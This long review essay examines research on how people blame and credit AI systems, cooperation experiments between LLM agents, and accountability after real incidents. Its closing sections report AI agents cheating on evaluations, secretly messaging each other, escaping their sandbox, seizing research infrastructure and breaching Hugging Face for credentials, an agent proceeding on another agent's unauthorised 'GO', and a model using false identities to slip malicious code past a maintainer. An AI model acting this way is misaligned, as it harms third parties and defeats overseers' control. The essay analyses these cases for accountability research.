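The result about planning seems to conflict with Joo's. In Joo's stories the AI system had plainly done something bad, so being able to plan made it seem more to blame. In the game nobody knew who was at fault, and a clever partner seemed less likely to have made the mistake. If Ruth's order disappeared and nobody knew why, a reputation for competence might reduce the blame placed on the agent, but it might increase that blame if everyone knew the agent had cancelled the order.

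Matsui and Koike (2021), in *Who Is to Blame?*, studied whether a partner's appearance affects how people assign responsibility. They had 319 people in Japan play an online game in which the participant and an animated agent each guessed what had made a sound. The game always ended in failure after three rounds, and a voice announced that one of them had made a mistake, without saying which. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their own responsibility at an average of 37 after playing with a robot-like agent and 53 after playing with an angel-like one. They rated the agent's responsibility at an average of 52 for the robot and 41 for the angel, but ratings of the agent didn't vary significantly with its appearance.

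Matsui and Koike think the agent's perceived capacity for experience explains some of this. However, they seem to have mixed up the two dimensions of mind in their questionnaire, which classed fear and pleasure as agency and memory as experience. A safer conclusion is that a drawing can change how much people blame themselves for a failure the researchers arranged in advance.

### Who chose the crime

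In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used stories about AI systems that act by themselves. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Fifty participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, giving the AI system an average of 78 and the user 45.

In later studies, Carro and Lagnado varied who chose to hack and swapped the roles of the person and the AI system. The table gives the average blame.

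| Story | Gave the instruction | Did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI system to hack | Person: 87 | AI: 47 |
| An AI system tells a person to hack | AI: 57 | Person: 87 |
| A person tells an AI system to make money, and it chooses to hack | Person: 50 | AI: 74 |
| An AI system tells a person to make money, and she chooses to hack | AI: 26 | Person: 94 |

People blamed whoever chose to hack without being told to, but they always blamed a person more than an AI system in the same position. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see machines as less autonomous. That explains why a machine that follows an order gets less blame than a person who could have refused, but it is less clear why a machine that *gives* a criminal order gets a blame rating of only 57.

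In another version, the AI system itself decides to seek power and hacks the accounts to get money for this. Participants rated its blame at 73, about the same as when it had chosen only the means. They apparently gave little weight to whether the system chose its own ends, although Strasser and Wilby thought it very important that machines can't.

Not every study finds that people blame machines less. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described fatal collisions with a pedestrian in which a main driver and a backup driver shared control of the car. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only the backup driver erred, by swerving into the pedestrian, people blamed a machine about as much as a person (50 and 53). When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, people blamed the human driver more than the machine, by about 17 points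 in one study and 13 in another. Blame for a machine as main driver averaged 57 if its backup was a person and 68 if its backup was also a machine.

So having a person in the car seems to reduce the machine's blame, but only if the person also made a mistake. The effect disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The ratings for the "machine" are also hard to interpret, because Awad and colleagues averaged the ratings for the car and its manufacturer. Their results may be better evidence about how much people blame car makers than about whether they blame cars.

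### Where the machine's share goes

Whom people blame also depends on which parties they can choose from. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, people blamed the user less but the AI system about as much as before. People also blamed the user less when the AI system was divided into two parts. In one study, a language model planned the hack and a separate tool carried it out. The user had still only asked for money, but her blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story mentioned a single AI system. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding another party didn't force people to blame the user less.

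Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign fault when they can no longer blame the machine. They first taught mock jurors some legal tests for fault, such as whether a party exercising reasonable care would have acted differently. Each juror then divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting a company's data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35% for the same act, but added that it could delete the data only because the deployer's settings allowed it.

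The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One gave the deployer all of the AI system's 15%. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%.

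In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". The count includes the second juror, who may only have been making the numbers add up. The victim or user gained more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 answers. Some of the leakage may just be people changing their minds, since the study had no comparison group that divided the fault again with the AI system still available to blame. But it suggests that if people couldn't blame Omar's agent, a few might blame Ruth for turning away her other buyer.

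Users often blame the company if they recognise that somebody designed the machine's behaviour. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a study of "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. In a scenario called "Simulated Authority", 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the LLM and 2 the user. When people hadn't noticed the manipulation or thought it was normal, they more often held the model or themselves responsible.

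### Outrage and credit

People can also assign less blame overall when a machine is involved. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies about sexism in hiring. When an algorithm rather than a person discriminated against women, people were less outraged and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Even Norwegian technology workers who knew a lot about AI were less outraged by the algorithm.

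Bigman and colleagues explain this by motive. People are outraged by prejudice, and they don't think an algorithm is prejudiced. They were more outraged if its programmers were men at a company known for sexism. The lack of a prejudiced motive is a good reason not to resent the algorithm, but a poor reason to go easier on the company. The women lose the same jobs either way, and a company that uses an algorithm without checking it for discrimination has been careless, even if nobody there dislikes women.

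Praise also fell. When a company reduced gender inequality in its hiring, its reputation improved less if an algorithm had done it than if employees had. This fits the explanation about motive, since an algorithm doesn't care about fairness either. But if the company bought the algorithm because it wanted to hire more women, it seems to deserve as much credit as if its staff had done the work.

It is harder to say how people assign credit when a person and a machine succeed together. If Nadia's report had persuaded the council, people might have praised her agent, and they might have thought less of her. Kawai and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more credit or blame for the result of a task if it acted autonomously, even though its autonomy hadn't contributed directly to the task. So people sometimes credit machines, but that doesn't mean they give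 the human partner less credit.

People may be reluctant to share credit that they could take themselves. Joo, Dong and Bocian found that people who had made a decision with an AI system tended to take responsibility for good outcomes but not for bad ones. People also do this when no machine is involved. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people favoured themselves in this way more than LLM agents did.

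In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) found no clear evidence of this bias. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app, then randomly told each one that they had come first or 68th out of 74. Students who had "won" felt somewhat more in control than those who had "lost", but the difference fell just short of significance. Their supposed ranking didn't significantly affect how much they thought the app had acted deliberately. With so few students, Jia and colleagues could easily have missed a real bias. Their questions also didn't really measure credit, since someone can think an app acted deliberately without admiring it.

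None of this shows whether an outsider would give Nadia less credit for using an agent. Researchers could test this by showing people the same successful report and varying only the stated author of the background chapter.

### Punishing something without a mind

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,559 people across two studies. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't think the agents had any mental states. They also didn't believe punishment would deter anyone or achieve retribution, and didn't want machines to have the assets and physical independence that legal punishment requires.

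These answers seem inconsistent, at least if punishment is for deterrence or retribution. Danaher's retribution gap might explain them, since people may want punishment even when there is no fitting target. Angela Smith's account of blame as protest offers another explanation. Participants may have wanted someone to acknowledge publicly that the harm was wrong, and "punish the machine" may have been the closest answer available.

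*'Hard AI Crime'* explains that even legal theorists who want punishment to prevent crime often hold that it must not exceed the offender's blameworthiness. If people are right that the machine has no mind, it is doubtful that the machine is blameworthy at all.

### Whether people's judgements are evidence

Kawai and colleagues suggest that experiments like theirs may provide evidence in the philosophical debate about whether machines can be moral agents. Carro and Lagnado make the more modest claim that they are describing how people judge, not how people should judge.

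The bolder view has some support. People have a lot of practice blaming each other, and their answers in these studies aren't arbitrary. In Awad and colleagues' first study, participants gave drivers who made a mistake about 63 points more blame than drivers who didn't. Nguyen and colleagues also asked their jurors whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When a juror's answers counted more against one party than another, the juror gave that party at least as much of the fault 84% of the time. Assigning the same shares at random would have produced this result 58% of the time. Followers of Strawson would add that these people take part in the practice on which responsibility depends.

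But the stories in these studies often assume what philosophers disagree about. Carro and Lagnado told their participants that the AI system had independently decided to hack the accounts. If it decided as a person does, perhaps it is to blame. Véliz and Keshet deny that any current system decides in that way, and participants who accept the story for the sake of the experiment haven't contradicted them.

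Another difficulty is that participants who call an AI system responsible for a loss may mean only that the system caused it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) stresses that causing something, being responsible for it and being to blame for it are separate judgements. In Kawai and colleagues' game, ratings of cause and responsibility correlated at 0.75 to 0.81, so many people may have treated the two questions as nearly the same. Awad and colleagues combined their ratings of cause and blame because they found no significant difference between them.

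People can separate causing a loss from being to blame for it when the story makes the difference obvious. When a user ordered the AI system to hack bank accounts, Carro and Lagnado's participants gave it 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame. That is still a lot of blame for something that deserves none on most of the philosophical accounts. Some participants may have had a theory of responsibility like Dennett's. Others may have thought it odd to answer zero when a researcher had asked how much the machine was to blame. Joo's percentages apparently started at 1%, so participants in two of the three studies couldn't have answered zero. Nguyen and colleagues allowed that answer, and most of their participants chose it in both cases.

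The judgements also change with things that shouldn't affect blame, such as whether someone likes Star Wars or whether a story describes a user's AI system as two parts or one. Blaming someone normally includes hearing excuses and sometimes changing one's mind, but these participants mostly gave a first reaction to a few paragraphs about strangers. Their answers would be better evidence if they had still blamed the machine after hearing the arguments for and against doing so.

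## Experiments in which AI agents cooperate with each other

People's judgements about machines in stories can't show what real machines intend. Researchers can get more direct evidence by watching AI agents deal with each other. Suppose Ruth uses an agent to sell her strawberries. It asks for $7 a kilo, Omar's agent offers $5, and they settle on $6. Several explanations fit that price. Each agent may have been looking for a price that both sides could accept, which would be a social intention. Both models may have split the difference out of habit, after learning from many examples of people doing so. Or Ruth and Omar may each have told their agent to be reasonable.

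It matters which explanation is right, because intentions affect responsibility. In Sarah Wu's three experiments on helping and hindering, the model that best fitted people's judgements of responsibility combined what a person seemed to intend with what that person caused. Yasseri and colleagues warn that human-like behaviour in machines may come from quite different processes. They mention Wikipedia's bots, which have had long conflicts with each other, presumably without any ill will.

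The explanations can overlap. A child who shares out of habit may also mean to be kind. But researchers can test for four signs that an agent intends to cooperate. Such an agent should respond to what its partner does, and it should keep cooperating when someone rewords its instructions without changing anything important. The reasons it gives should match what it does, and something inside the model should represent the partner's interests and affect the agent's choices.

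### Foraging with a partner

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Noah Okada and colleagues gave pairs of AI agents a game that 764 people had already played. A player chooses one of nine locations in a line, with a predator at the far end. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9. But players who go further are more likely to be attacked by the predator, and they lose 10 points if attacked. Players have to learn the risk from experience.

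After 120 rounds alone, each player played another 60 with a partner. Both predicted where the other would go and privately chose a location, then both went to the midpoint of the two choices, rounded up. If one chose 3 and the other 6, they went to location 5, and each got 25 points if the predator stayed away.

All 800 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024. Okada and colleagues gave each agent a short description of its attitude to risk, so that partners' preferences would often differ.

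Both people and agents moved towards their partners. Among people, the more cautious partner moved 0.34 of a location on average, and the bolder one moved 0.54. Among agents, the more cautious partner moved further than the bolder one (0.67 against 0.36).

Some of the apparent compromise may just be an agent learning about the game and following its prompt. Moving towards your partner may seem considerate, because it isn't an obvious way to get what you want in this game. If you want to end up at 5 and expect your partner to choose 3, you should choose 7. But a cautious agent might also move forward because it has found that going further earns more points. The agents meant to be averse to risk had a particular reason to do this, because their prompt described the best choice as "the one with the highest average payoff". They earned 7.7 points a round alone and 15.9 with a bold partner. Of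 the four kinds of pair, the average choice rose only in the two that included such an agent.

Okada and colleagues tried to allow for this by fitting a formula to each player's choices. It keeps updating the player's own preferences as she learns, and gives each location a value of roughly

value = *w* × (closeness to where she expects her partner to go) + (1 − *w*) × (her own preference).

A player with a *w* of 0 ignores its partner, one with a *w* of 1 only tries to match the partner, and one with a negative *w* moves away to cancel out the partner's choice. The average *w* was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. About 42% of the agents had a *w* of 0 or less, compared with 22% of the people.

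However, the agents' average depended heavily on which descriptions the researchers paired. It was 0.39, higher than the human average, when they paired a "risk-averse" agent with a neutral one, and 0.00 when they paired a bold agent with a neutral one. A different mix of pairs would have given a different average, so it is hard to say how much weight this model gives to a partner in general.

The round-by-round results give clearer evidence against a social intention. For each location a person was ahead of her partner, she tended to move back about 0.37 of a location in the next round, while an agent moved back only about 0.08. People also responded to their partner's latest move, stepping back about 0.15 of a location if the partner had just stepped forward by one. The agents' response was about 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from no response.

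Okada and colleagues call the human response reciprocity, because people seemed to meet a concession with one of their own. But someone who just wanted to keep the midpoint where it was would also step back when her partner stepped forward. The agents showed very little of this response, so their moves toward their partners were mostly not reactions to what those partners had just done.

The researchers note that they tested only one model and never paired an agent with a person. The descriptions may also have made the agents more predictable than people, leaving their partners less to adjust to.

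### Repeated games between models

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used simpler games in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play ten-round games with each other and with simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the programs defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round but never again after that one defection.

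GPT-4 returned the program's one defection but not the nine cooperative moves that followed. This may not have been a grudge, because defecting also earned it more points. When told beforehand that the program would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds.

GPT-4 did worse in a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers football and the other ballet. If both go to football, the football fan gets 10 points and the ballet fan 7. If both go to the ballet, the scores are reversed, and if they go to different places, neither gets anything. People often solve this by taking turns. When a program alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so they met only half the time. GPT-4 scored 50 points over ten rounds, whereas taking turns would have given it 85.

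When asked what its partner, a program, would do next, GPT-4 answered correctly from round 5 onwards. But it didn't use this information in its own choices until the researchers had it make a prediction before each move, and then it began taking turns. The researchers also had 195 people play with GPT-4. People coordinated better with the version that predicted first, and were more likely to think it was human.

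In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programs that cooperated with a fixed probability in each round. They first checked that the models understood the rules and could follow the history of the game. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and readily forgave opponents that defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

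A random opponent doesn't react to cooperation or defection, so a player who realised this would earn most by always defecting. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing by being forgiving, which makes their cooperation look more like a habit than a strategy. This habit seems to depend a lot on training, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 come from the same company but behaved very differently.

All these models are now more than two years old, and many newer ones reason at length before they answer. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms, and groups with more of them earned less overall. Perhaps cooperation is a model's first reaction, and reasoning overrides it. Li and Shirado note that people are similar, and we don't usually call giving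 unintentional just because the giver didn't calculate. What a model reasons about probably matters too, since GPT-4 coordinated better when it had to think about its partner.

### Changing the wording

An agent that cooperates only because its prompt tells it to may not itself be cooperative, just as following instructions to cheat didn't make GPT-4 dishonest. Researchers can check for this by changing the prompt. An agent with a real social intention would change its behavior only in response to facts that bear on how it should treat its partner.

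Akata and colleagues renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and added different cover stories, and GPT-4 nearly always remained unforgiving. But it started to cooperate again when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The possibility of a mistake is a good reason to forgive someone, so GPT-4 was responding to a relevant fact. It may have learned this from text in which people forgive mistakes, but people also learn it from each other.

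Cooperation can also change with the language of the rules, although the language doesn't affect what a player owes her partner. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that some GPT-4o players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin.

Researchers can miss problems like this if they look only at models' overall cooperation rates. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced people's overall behaviour in a range of games, even without assigned personalities. Such models could help researchers choose which experiments to run on people. But two groups can cooperate equally often for different reasons, as the people and agents in Okada's study may have done when they moved towards their partners.

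### Using the work of an unknown partner

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models without telling them that they had partners. The study followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves through a shared software cache.

The researchers ran agents in groups of four. Each agent got a short arithmetic problem and storage that all four shared, though its prompt described the storage as attached to its workspace. Two agents in each group needed each other's results. In one group, for example, the first agent had to multiply the digit sum of 861298, which is 34, by the digit sum of a number that only the second agent had. That number was 659838, whose digits add up to 39, and the second agent needed the 34 from the first.

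When these agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both checked the storage and found it empty. Each saved its own result, checked again, found the other's result and used it to get the right answer, 1,326. Both agents in the pair succeeded in 48 of 50 groups. In a follow-up, they succeeded in 49 of 50 groups with shared storage, but in none when each agent secretly had its own. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and found 47 successes with shared storage and none with separate storage.

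These agents cooperated in that neither could have succeeded without the other's work. But they had no shared intention in Bratman's sense, which requires each party to know about the other.

Among the other models in the original experiment, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 read each other's entries in all 40 groups that the researchers could count, but those running on Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50, and those on Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. This was mainly because the Sonnet and Gemini agents rarely or never saved their own results, so their partners had little or nothing to read. When the researchers put the missing results into the storage themselves, the Gemini agents used them to find the right answer in all 50 groups.

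Much of Astra's success depended on the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", which doesn't mention other agents. Without it, Astra's agents read each other's entries in only 1 of 50 groups, instead of all 50, because they checked the storage once, while it was still empty, and never looked again. In the first set of results, the agents had mostly been checking their notes as instructed, though someone who saw only those results might have concluded that Astra was good at teamwork.

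Some agents may still have saved their results in the hope that someone would read them. Abrahamsson and colleagues think their findings count against this, because agents saved results about as often when the storage was private. But the prompts were identical, so an agent hoping for a reader couldn't tell when the storage was private. A better test would be to tell some agents that others can see the storage and tell the rest that nobody can.

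### The reasons agents give

Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the reasoning that agents wrote before each step. Of 381 agents that needed a partner's result and read another agent's entry, only 21 had mentioned anyone else, and none of Astra's 100 had. One agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the missing value "should be in the cache from another worker". But 20 of the 21 mentions came before the agent had seen anything saved by another agent, so these agents probably guessed from the wording of the task that others existed. Written reasoning may leave out much of what affects a model's choice, but Astra's agents described looking up a value, which is enough to explain what they did.

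After each round of the foraging game, Okada and colleagues asked players to rate how much credit or blame they deserved compared with their partner, from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own). On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit for a win than blame for a loss, while for agents the difference was 0.031.

This doesn't necessarily make the agents fairer than people, because they chose the middle of the scale, "equally both of us", 74% of the time, which left little room for bias. The human bias came mostly from the partner who had made the safer choice, who on average claimed 0.47 of the credit but accepted only 0.30 of the blame. Accepting less blame may have been reasonable, since the pair would have been safer at the location this partner chose. Agents in the same position took about 0.43 of both the credit and the blame.

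People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences tended to be less biased (correlation −0.25). For agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 after the researchers adjusted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers conclude that agents' judgements of responsibility had little to do with how much the agents compromised, and they warn against relying on such judgements to oversee AI systems.

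The warning is sensible, but the contrast with people is less certain. The same adjustment reduced the human correlation to −0.13, and the remaining gap between people and agents could easily be due to chance, though another version of the analysis did find a significant difference. The set-up also gave agents little chance to connect their choices with their ratings, because the researchers asked for each in a separate prompt. Llama's only record of its choices in earlier rounds was a table of results, so it was judging its own conduct much as it would judge a stranger's. It answered with a number and no explanation.

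### How models judge teammates

LLMs also seem to judge human teamwork differently from how people do. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked ten models, including the one Okada and colleagues used, to judge two people who try to lift a box together. The prompt gave each person's strength, their effort, and the force they exerted, which is strength multiplied by effort.

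Suppose Ann and Bob try to lift a box that needs a force of 5. Ann has a strength of 2 and tries as hard as she can, while Bob has a strength of 10 and makes a 20% effort. Each exerts a force of 2, so the box stays on the floor. Most of us would blame Bob, and people's ratings best matched a rule based on how hard each person tried and how much harder they could have tried. But the ratings from most of the models best matched a rule based only on force, which would blame Ann and Bob equally.

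The models differed from people mainly when they judged failures, and larger models tended to match people's ratings more closely. A related study, *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, found similar results when three models were asked to assign responsibility and to hand out rewards. The ten models in the box study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

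A model that blames Ann as much as Bob overlooks that Bob could easily have done more, a fact that is central to most ideas of control. The model might still be responsible for its own actions, since a person can be a terrible judge of others and still be to blame for what she does. But it would have trouble meeting Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that an agent see itself as a fair target for blame, because if it can't tell Bob's laziness from Ann's weakness, it probably can't tell which of its own failures it should answer for.

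### Looking inside the model

All this evidence comes from what agents do or write. For a more direct test, researchers could look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents what the agent's partner stands to lose, then weaken that pattern and see whether the agent stopped compromising. If it did, and weakening unrelated patterns made no difference, the partner's losses would seem to have influenced the agent's choices.

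Lindsey inserted a known concept into a model's activity, which shows that interventions of this general kind are possible. Neither Okada and colleagues nor Abrahamsson and colleagues tried one. The foraging game would be a good place to start because Meta has published Llama 3.3's weights, so anyone can examine them.

Even a clear result would not by itself show that an agent was trying to help its partner, since a confidence trickster also keeps track of what his victim stands to lose and acts on it. To find out, researchers would have to test the agent in situations where helping would reduce its own reward. They should also include some where the helpful move looks unhelpful. For example, they could change the foraging game so that a player increases her partner's earnings by moving away. An agent that had only learned to move toward its partner would still do so.

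## What happened to responsibility in real incidents

When an AI system harms someone outside a laboratory, the police, companies and courts must decide whom to hold responsible without knowing what went on inside its model. The clearest examples so far are a fatal car crash in 2018 and a computer break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

### A death in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if the car made a mistake. Vasquez was looking down just before the crash, and police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

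The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. But its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

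Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. A judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

So the company paid, and its employee took the criminal blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator, despite having little control over what went wrong, may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

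Vasquez fits this description only partly. The Safety Board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez knew watching the road was her job, and nothing stopped her from doing it, so she roughly meets the traditional conditions of control and knowledge. But people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever needs them, and the Board criticised Uber for doing too little about this. Uber's managers were in much the same position as the gym manager who didn't bother to show John round. Blaming Vasquez doesn't excuse them, but she is the only person prosecutors charged.

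### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software, with nobody in a role like Vasquez's. It turned off some of its usual safeguards for the tests, and the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The people who wrote the tasks hadn't realised that some were impossible.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, and obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections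 of code.

The attack was also pointless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of these agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the scoring program would check *how* they got the answers, but OpenAI's version didn't.

OpenAI also published a technical report, which contains most of the evidence against the company. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't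 connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, this is a case of many hands, like the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. One team knew something in May, the staff on call knew more in June, and the people with the authority to stop the tests apparently knew too little in July. It may be hard to say how much blame any of them deserves. But the company as a whole had the information and could have arranged for the right people to receive it. It also had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running that software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

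OpenAI blames its procedures rather than the staff who let the test continue in June, though the staff would have been easy to blame, and it doesn't name them. However, the company has dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. The paper calls the dismissals "telling" but doesn't show that the alarms were the reason for them.

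### What the agents wrote

If human employees had done this, we would want to know whether they realised it was wrong. Some of the agents wrote that it was. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and declined to take part, and another tried to stop a transfer of private data. Others wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined in anyway.

In one case, an agent paused after concluding that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some of the models that cheated in Köbis and colleagues' dice study were similarly obedient. An employee who gave in this easily would still be to blame, but we might doubt that an agent responds to moral reasons in an intelligible pattern if a stranger's message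 can outweigh them so quickly.

Some agents showed surprising restraint. One proposed sending a polite email to a dataset's owner to ask for access, described this as an ethical concern, and invited the others to consent or veto it. Another rejected the idea because it would have meant manipulating a real person. OpenAI takes exchanges like this as a sign that some ethical boundaries remained active. Perhaps they did, but refusing to send a misleading email while taking part in something comparable to a burglary shows an odd sense of proportion.

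It is also unclear which machine we would blame. Most of the activity came from agents running on one unreleased model, and the agents that refused may have been running on it too. Blaming the model would mean blaming it for something that some of its copies may have declined to do. If we blame the individual agents instead, most of them stopped running within days, before anyone had identified them. OpenAI has quarantined the model's weights, which prevents further harm, but Schmitz and Bryson wouldn't count this as punishment.

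### An attempt to deceive a person

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 showed less restraint towards people when it used false identities to try to get malicious code past a real software maintainer. The model was trying to exploit the maintainer's trust that the other contributors were who they claimed to be, whereas hacking a server exploits a flaw in a program.

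If the maintainer had approved the code, he would have had good reason to feel betrayed, but it is hard to say by whom. On Hawley's account of trust, he would have believed that the contributors were committed to offering honest work, but they had no such commitment because they didn't exist. Whether the model had one depends on who is right in the dispute between Keshet, Fenoglio and their opponents. The Institute and Anthropic could certainly owe him something. If he hadn't agreed to take part in a test, the people who ran it should explain how he became involved, and they would be at fault if they could have expected the model to approach outsiders.

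The Institute did disclose the attempt, but it was reporting on its own test, and the model was the obvious target for public anger. Someone who reads that Mythos 5 lied to a maintainer may not think to ask who gave it the opportunity.

### Who answered and who paid

Accountability starts with explaining what happened, and OpenAI did so fairly quickly after the Hugging Face break-in. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, disclosed the incident publicly the next day, and published its findings on 26 August. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and delayed some of its research while it strengthened its safeguards.

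Hugging Face was lenient with OpenAI. It had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was behind it. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 31 July he said that companies should be accountable for mistakes like this, but that Hugging Face wouldn't go to court for now.

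Delangue may have reacted like the players who were lenient when dice had determined the move, though he also had practical reasons to be forgiving. The two companies were working together on the security problem, and a business that depends on AI developers might not want to sue one of the largest. Neither company has announced compensation, so Hugging Face seems to have paid for the clean-up.

A group of 15 states demanded explanations from OpenAI. On 29 September a public-interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), asked a California court to order the company to stop such break-ins. OpenAI calls that suit meritless, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November.

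California Attorney General Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of avoiding the second stage of accountability, in which somebody else asks the questions. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The complaint also says OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all these incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times.

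California and OpenAI also disagree about how serious the other incidents were. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has found none as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California points to a case in June, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. It alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data there. If so, the Australian officials who ran the portal and anyone whose information was in it have the strongest claim to an explanation, but a lawsuit in San Francisco may not give them one.

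No court has ruled yet. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's two defendant organisations would owe up to $200,000 each, less than the roughly $400,000 worth of free computing that METR used in its investigation. A judge could count the violations quite differently. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through misconduct, and seeks court orders that could change how the company tests its models. These remedies might cost far more.

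### Agents with motives and companies with duties

People who write about these incidents often describe the agents in much the same terms as criminals. METR writes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated" by the wish to understand the scoring program, and that one agent orchestrated the work of hundreds of others. According to The Decoder, METR has also urged AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. Delangue called the attacker "something quite autonomous".

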